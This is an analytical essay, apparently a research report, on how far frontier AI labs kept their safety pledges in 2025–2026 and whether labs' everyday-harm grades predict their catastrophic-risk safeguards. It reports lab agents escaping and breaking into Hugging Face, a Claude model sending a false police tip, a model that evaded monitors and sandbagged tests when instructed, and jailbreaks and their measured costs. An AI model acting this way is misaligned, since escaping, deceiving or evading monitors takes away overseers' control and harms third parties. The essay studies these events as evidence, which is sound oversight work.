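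Some of the published frameworks allow a lab to weaken its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. Stein-Perlman quotes three such clauses from 2025. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's clause allowed a similar change if a rival's conduct posed a serious risk to the world, and committed the company to press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, while xAI had no such clause.

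There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. Suppose one unguarded model gives terrorists a 5% chance of carrying out an attack, and a second unguarded model would raise it to 5.5%. The second lab can truthfully say that its safeguards would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point. But if the second lab had released its model first, the other lab could have said the same. OpenAI's condition that it stay more careful than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but that limit still depends on the least careful lab. Teams in the racing model also take more risks when a rival is close behind.

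Anthropic went further when it dropped its commitment to pause in version 3 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

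The new policy added some checks. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and pay an outside reviewer about once a year to assess whether the company followed its main procedures. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must approve the decision. But the policy also lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do separately from what it will do alone, and the Future of Life Institute describes the second list as less ambitious.

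Anthropic's defenders could say that it was being honest about a promise no company could keep alone, since pausing while its rivals continued would have left the most dangerous models to less careful companies. Anthropic also announced the change openly, which a dishonest lab would have been less likely to do. But a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and intense competition creates that disadvantage. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to do nothing that would much interfere with its business plans.

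METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had helped Anthropic develop the original policy. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never reach a point where anyone felt obliged to stop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should write such requirements into law.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The finding is partly a judgement, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can compare the old and new versions of the frameworks. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development,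 and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time, and none offered to stop first.

### The Pentagon's terms

The same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models because it wanted to keep limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost the contract, and the Pentagon then labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products.

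Anthropic's refusal is some of the strongest evidence that a lab will accept a loss for a principle. The government was pressing the company to give in, and one that cared only about revenue would probably have done so. The refusal may also have improved Anthropic's standing with employees and customers who dislike military work, but it could not have counted on that to make up for the loss.

The refusal is weaker evidence of how well Anthropic controls what its models do, because a company can refuse to sell a product for certain purposes and still not know what its customers do with it. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters later pressed Amodei about an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had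 made the final decision.

The two decisions of February 2026 also had different stakes. Turning down the Pentagon lost Anthropic money and political goodwill, but the company could still train better models. Keeping its promise to pause might have prevented that. One explanation is that Anthropic is more willing to give up revenue for its principles than to fall behind its competitors. Two decisions are too few to establish this, and Anthropic would reply that it needs to stay near the front to influence how others behave.

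### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Mythos too dangerous for general release. Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and it could write working attacks on them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The Information reported that Anthropic gave the model to selected partners instead of the public. The partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, use it to find and repair weaknesses before criminals can exploit them.

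No government required this restraint. Anthropic chose to give up sales to the public, which gave defenders time to prepare. But the choice also served the company's interests. Releasing such a powerful hacking tool to the public could have led to attacks within days, and investigators could have traced them to the model. Large partners could still use it in the meantime, and news of its abilities advertised Anthropic's technical lead. A fairly careless lab might have made the same decision out of self-interest.

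Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. We would expect both steps from a company that takes more care as the stakes rise.

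Another safeguard reduced customers' everyday privacy. Anthropic made 30-day data retention mandatory for Fable customers so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's protections. The company acknowledged that this carried "real costs" with customers. A rating based only on how Anthropic treated private data would have counted the policy against it, even though the policy was meant to prevent a much larger harm.

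On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order included Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply with the directive, but that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe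 releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tested could reproduce the demonstration. If that is right, the suspension removed very little danger. But the government had not published its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so outsiders had mostly Anthropic's side of the argument.

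Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The suspension shows that the government could stop a release within hours, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's own caution, because the company thought the model was safe enough to sell.

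### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

When OpenAI was about to release its new model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies and said it hoped to release the model broadly in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

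OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, Fortune reported. An executive order signed that month called only for a voluntary system, in which companies could give the government up to 30 days of early access. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after officials had forced its main rival's best models offline, and it had good reason to expect the same if it refused. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information.

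Cybersecurity Dive quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. The objection has some merit, since a delay can leave hospitals or banks without help in fixing their software, but it also matches OpenAI's commercial interest. The preview is therefore weak evidence about how cautious OpenAI would have been if nobody had asked.

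### When the labs' own agents went wrong

According to the nonprofits suing the labs, OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's later account of its response, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not give the length of time the agents went unnoticed, which is one of the most important facts for judging whether the company could contain a more dangerous system.

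Once OpenAI knew, it immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored more limited access fairly soon, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI says these steps caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

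The company also expanded its monitoring. Before the incident, it monitored the work it thought riskiest but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all such training and testing for its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something suspicious. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The alert target is a great improvement on a delay of days, but it is measured from detection, so an agent that hid its actions could still go undetected for much longer.

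OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for customers at the time of the break-in and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, the company already had the protection it needed but had failed to apply it to its own research. Shortly before, the Future of Life Institute had identified a related weakness, using evidence from before the incident. It reported that outside testing of OpenAI's flagship model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and it recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of such use first. By September OpenAI had introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. That supports the labs' claim that they learn from mistakes, but OpenAI made this change only after another company had been harmed.

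On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

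The two delays show that neither lab could be relied on to spot its own agents' mistakes quickly. They are not evidence that Anthropic is worse at monitoring, because a false tip does far less damage than a break-in and a single message is harder to notice. Both labs disclosed their failures and restricted their own research in response, which is a bigger sacrifice than an apology. But as with most of the everyday harms, they responded to failures better than they prevented them.

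### Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

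The reported "pause" was several partial halts, and other development continued throughout. The two-week halt in reinforcement learning followed the Hugging Face incident and covered some of Astra's training. After the warning about Astra's abilities, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security standards. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August.

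On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Two days later, 27 days after the first public warning, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

Astra did much better in OpenAI's tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the company's previous model. When people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its task. Without the safeguards that customers' versions have, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

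But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught. OpenAI's monitoring is supposed to catch a model that training has failed to make safe, so a model that can evade the monitors weakens that second line of defence, even if it has shown less inclination to misbehave.

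On the favourable reading, OpenAI applied its own rule to a valuable product, warned the public within a day, delayed the launch and published findings that its critics could use against it. To avoid the trouble, it could have argued that Astra fell just short of Critical, because the definition leaves room for judgement. The disclosure about monitoring is particularly good evidence of honesty, since few outsiders could have discovered the problem.

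An unfavourable reading is that OpenAI set the test, judged the results and released the model in less than four weeks. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the frameworks lists a halt in development among the measures for Critical models, yet OpenAI halted only part of its work. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its safety advisers, although a board committee can reverse the leaders' decision. The company had been through a frightening incident only weeks before and would have faced severe criticism for carrying on as usual. So the delay shows that OpenAI's framework can slow a launch by weeks, but it is still unknown whether the framework could stop one for a year.

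### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

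Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The delay shows that it was still willing to slow down without that promise, but also that it now decides for itself when and for how long. No government required the delay, and six weeks is a long time when several companies are closely matched. Unless Anthropic had an undisclosed technical reason to wait, it chose to risk losing ground to competitors.

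The six-week delay may still have done little to postpone the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and the announcement does not slow its rivals. The estimate comes from a model, so it is uncertain. It also does not measure Anthropic's sincerity, since one company can make a real sacrifice and barely change what the industry does. The delay may also help more than the forecast suggests if Anthropic uses it to fix a weakness that would otherwise have led to a theft or an escape.

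### Who made the labs hold back?

The table compares the main episodes by what caused the restraint and what it cost.

| Episode | Main cause of the restraint | What the lab gave up | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stronger protections, May 2025 | Its own policy | Computing power and some harmless answers | The launch of Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI's High rating for biology, July 2025 | Its own framework | The cost of safeguards | The launch of ChatGPT Agent |
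| Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms, February 2026 | Its own choice | A contract and other defence customers | Development of new models |
| Limited release of Mythos, April 2026 | Its own choice, with some commercial advantages | Sales to the public | Use by selected partners |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | Government order | 19 days of access | Anthropic's other models |
| Preview of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government request | A broad launch in June | Use by about 20 companies |
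| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Its own choice after an incident | Two weeks of some training, and longer for the largest run | Smaller-scale work |
| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's framework | Part of a month's development | Work that met the new standards |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Its own choice | At least six weeks of its main training | Smaller-scale research |

Labs took more care as their models became more dangerous. In 2025 they added safeguards and, as far as outsiders can tell, still launched on schedule. By late 2026 they were interrupting training, the activity they have most reason to protect. But the delays lasted only weeks, and no lab in the table gave up a model permanently. The danger was also growing quickly, and in the precaution model a company can be more careful than ever while the expected harm to everyone else increases.

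The evidence is also uneven, because almost all of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish more than other labs and had the most powerful models at the time. Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI may have faced no comparable decision or made one in private, so a missing entry does not mean that the lab failed a test.

### What the law now requires

In several of these episodes, a lab was following a rule it had written for itself. California's SB 53 has given such rules some legal force since 1 January 2026 by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI may therefore have been meeting a legal duty as well as keeping a promise when it slowed its work on Astra. The law was also in force when Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause, and a duty to follow a framework does little to restrain a company if the company can rewrite the framework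 when it becomes inconvenient.

SB 53 also requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours. These requirements could matter a great deal for honesty, because labs have had wide discretion over what to disclose. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents.

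However, the law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company but injures nobody might not qualify, so the law could miss precursors like the one in July. The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so an escape it fails to notice doesn't trigger them.

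The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, and New York's is $3 million for repeated violations. In early 2026, Meta took in $3 million about every seven minutes. A lab that obeys these laws will probably do so because it fears bad publicity or a stricter law, or because it wants to obey.

Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further on checking by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditor will assess whether a company has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. That should make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a promise, but a company that promised very little can still pass. The chemical industry's experience is another reason for caution, since independent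 certification had no clear effect on accidents there.

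## Do labs with worse everyday records also do worse on catastrophic risk?

To compare labs' records on everyday harms and catastrophic risk, someone has to rate several labs on both, by the same standards and at the same time. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closest to this. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, grades nine companies from A+ to F in six domains. One domain is Current Harms, and two others, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, concern catastrophic risk.

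### How the index works

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators and gave it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The experts graded only domains within their expertise and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and keeps the individual grades confidential.

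Most of the evidence came from company documents, news reports and published test results. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the suspension of Fable 5, the break-in at Hugging Face or the delay to Astra.

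Current Harms has nine indicators. Four are sets of standard tests that measure, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests or lies under pressure. Three cover privacy, the marking of AI-generated content, and whether users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. The institute added the other two, serious incidents and military use, in 2026.

The institute says the domain's tests miss many harms that are hard to measure, such as damage to education and to people's ability to think for themselves. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The domain also goes beyond everyday harms by including military use, which can kill many people at once, and a test that asks models expert questions about dangerous viruses.

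Safety Frameworks grades a company's framework on points such as how it identifies dangers and who has authority to act on them. Existential Safety covers a company's plans for controlling far more capable AI, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, and its safety research.

### The grades and the correlation

The numbers in brackets come from the index's own scale, which runs from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F.

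| Company | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) | D+ (1.3) |
| OpenAI | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | D (1.0) |
| Meta | D- (0.7) | C- (1.7) | F (0) |
| Z.ai | C- (1.7) | D- (0.7) | F (0) |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- (1.7) | D- (0.7) | F (0) |
| xAI | F (0) | D (1.0) | F (0) |
| DeepSeek | D- (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) |
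| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) |

The institute does not calculate correlations between these columns, but anyone can do so from the published grades. If *x* is a company's number for Current Harms and *y* is its number for Safety Frameworks, the correlation is:

*r* = sum of (*x* − mean *x*)(*y* − mean *y*) ÷ √[sum of (*x* − mean *x*)² × sum of (*y* − mean *y*)²]

For all nine companies, *r* = 5.28 ÷ √(7.36 × 7.76) = 0.70

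For the six companies below the top three, *r* = 0.29 ÷ √(2.92 × 2.07) = 0.12

Across all nine companies, those with worse grades for everyday harms also tend to have worse grades for their safety frameworks. But most of this correlation comes from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.2 on Current Harms and 2.3 on Safety Frameworks, while the other six average 0.8 and 0.7. Among those six, the two grades are almost uncorrelated.

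Both results are very uncertain. With nine companies, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so 0.70 only just qualifies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.93. For the six lower-ranked companies, the interval runs from −0.77 to 0.85, which is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Leaving out the top three also narrows the range of grades, which usually weakens a correlation. Changing a single grade can also make a large difference. If the reviewers had given Meta a C- for Current Harms instead of a D-, the correlation among the six would have been 0.48.

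Existential Safety adds little evidence. Its correlation with Current Harms is 0.75 across the nine companies, but all six of the lower companies received an F, so the correlation mostly reflects the same gap between the top three companies and the other six.

### Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba

Meta's framework grade is a full letter higher than its grade for everyday harms. Reviewers criticised its record on children's safety but praised its framework for "strong threat modeling", meaning its analysis of how a catastrophe might happen. The institute also had no results for Meta's model on any of the four collections of tests, so Meta, unlike other companies, could not make up for bad incidents with good test scores.

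The gap has widened since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which gave Meta a D+ in both domains. Meta may have begun to take catastrophic risk more seriously while courts were still dealing with its older failures, or it may only have written a better document. Reviewers noted that the framework gives Meta's board no power over whether to release a model.

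Unlike Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba did better on Current Harms (C-) than on Safety Frameworks (D-). Neither has published a framework, but Alibaba's models had the highest score on one general safety test, at 0.98 out of 1, and Z.ai's had the highest on a test of whether models refuse requests across 314 categories of risk, at 0.94. Z.ai's score is less reassuring than it looks, because the company publishes the weights of its best model with nothing to prevent users from removing the safeguards.

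Another limit of the index is that a company can earn a better grade for a thorough policy that commits it to less. Between December and July, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, yet its framework grade rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for dropping the promise but judged its framework the most detailed of the nine.

### Other reasons why the grades might agree

Good management could produce good grades in both domains, but so could several other things, including the halo effect seen in other company ratings. Reviewers who graded both domains may have let their general opinion of a company affect both grades. Outsiders cannot check for this because the individual grades are confidential. The institute could reduce the problem by having one panel grade everyday harms and another grade frameworks.

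Openness probably affects the rankings as well. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI skipped the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh, though it had also been through a serious scandal over sexualised images. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

A large company can afford more testers, lawyers and policy staff, which should help it handle both everyday harms and catastrophic risk. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Meta and Alibaba are very large and both score well below Anthropic.

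National rules may explain part of the difference between Chinese and American companies. China requires companies to label AI-generated content, so Chinese companies do well on that indicator by obeying the law. But China has no binding national rules on the risks of frontier AI, whereas California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Z.ai's and Alibaba's uneven grades may therefore reflect Chinese law more than their managers' priorities.

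The two domains also overlap. Current Harms includes tests of whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks and weapons, so a company that improves its safeguards against catastrophic misuse will also raise its grade on everyday harms. This would produce some correlation even if the company ignored fraud, privacy and harm to lonely teenagers.

The companies rank very differently from their overall grades on the test most relevant to a pandemic, which asks hazardous questions about viruses. Anthropic's model scored 42.3, xAI's 43.9, OpenAI's 84.0 and Google's 99.5, with lower scores being better. xAI came close to Anthropic, the best company in the index, despite getting an F for Current Harms.

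### What it costs to break a model's safeguards

A safety framework is a document, so a better comparison would measure how well the safeguards work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, did this for four models in July. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, trying to get the models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, among other threats. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one.

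| Company and model | Grade for Current Harms | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | B- | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | C | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | Under $300 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | F | $58 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 fell to $24. These figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, not its market price. They are also based on an attacker who makes little effort, so an expert could probably do better. FAR.AI held some attacks back and does not treat the two strongest models as secure.

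The order in the table is compatible with the companies' everyday grades, since Anthropic is at the top and xAI at the bottom. But four companies are too few for this to mean much. Even if everyday grades were unrelated to the strength of safeguards, a compatible order would come up by chance about one time in six.

Google is the most informative case because it has the same everyday grade as OpenAI, yet OpenAI's safeguards cost more than 46 times as much to break. Google's were much closer in strength to those of xAI, which had a failing grade. Lawsuits would have been an even worse guide than grades, because OpenAI has faced far more of them over its chatbot than Google has and had much stronger safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks.

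Each company's earlier evidence on biological safeguards would have been a better guide than its everyday record. Of these four companies, Anthropic and OpenAI had published the best evidence in 2025 that they could block dangerous biological answers, and a year later they had the two models that FAR.AI could not break. Such a pattern is easy to find in hindsight, but it fits the evidence from other industries, where past conduct predicted very similar conduct better than it predicted other conduct.

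Newer figures, for models released in November 2026, suggest that Google is still behind OpenAI. They come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports how often attempts to misuse a model succeed.

| Model | Chemical weapons: attempts that succeeded | Biological weapons: attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
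| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Google's rate is about four times Astra's for chemical weapons and about twice Astra's for biological ones. Even low rates matter when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, 20 attempts would give a 69% chance of at least one success against Neon on chemical weapons and a 25% chance against Astra. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the user before the twentieth. Gray Swan's percentages and FAR.AI's costs measure different things, so we can't use them to tell whether Google has narrowed the gap since July.

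xAI's position may have changed as well. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that Grok 4.6 detected malicious requests effectively without refusing legitimate work. According to xAI, it was the only model to score above 50% both at refusing disguised or hazardous tasks and at completing routine ones. Recognising a hidden danger is not the same as withstanding the attacks that broke Grok 4.5, so the newer model could still be cheap to break. But the result suggests that a company with a very poor everyday record can improve one important safeguard when it decides to.

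Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* attributes stronger safeguards to investment rather than to more intelligent models. Models' general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. If resistance depends mainly on investment, a company can build strong protection against bioweapons while neglecting its teenage users.

### What repeated measurement could show

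The July grades cannot show whether everyday conduct predicts anything, because both sets of grades describe the same companies at the same time. The December edition allows a first attempt at prediction. It covers all nine companies except Mistral, and the table compares its grades with the July grades.

| Comparison for the eight companies | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Current Harms in December and Safety Frameworks in July | 0.62 |
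| Safety Frameworks in December and in July | 0.93 |
| Change in Current Harms and change in Safety Frameworks | 0.11 |

The first figure seems to show that everyday grades predict later framework grades, but a company's earlier framework grade predicted its later one much better. Eight companies are too few to show whether the everyday grade adds anything to that prediction. The third figure shows that companies whose everyday grades improved were hardly more likely to improve their framework grades, and Meta's two grades moved in opposite directions. The institute also added incidents and military use to Current Harms between the two editions, so some grades may have changed only because the definition did.

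A better study would use the same tests on every new model for several years. Gray Swan already has much of what this would require, since it tests for sycophancy, "dark patterns" (ways of manipulating users) and help with weapons. Researchers could ask whether companies whose current models flatter and manipulate people go on to release models with weaker safeguards against bioweapons. They would need to control for the strength of each company's earlier safeguards, because otherwise the results would only show that weak safeguards tend to stay weak.

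A study would also need to test several models from each company. Google released two models within a week in November, and Gray Swan found that one cheated on ordinary tasks in 8.0% of runs and the other in 18.6%. Google's results could therefore look very different depending on which model was tested. They could also depend on when it was tested. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores change from one day to the next, which suggests that companies keep adjusting their safeguards after release.

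The small number of frontier labs is harder to overcome. Researchers would need about 85 independent companies to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, the value in the earlier illustration. Testing ten OpenAI models would tell them much more about OpenAI, but would still add only one company to the sample. Repeated tests of one lab could still show whether its everyday failures tend to come before weaknesses in its more important safeguards.

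Test scores also leave out a company's release decisions, which matter most. For every major release, someone would have to record which safety tests the company had promised, whether it finished them before the launch, and whether it delayed the launch when a result was bad. Outsiders could then compare those decisions with how the company had handled complaints about its earlier products. Companies announce some delays, but they seldom disclose when they launched on schedule despite a bad result.
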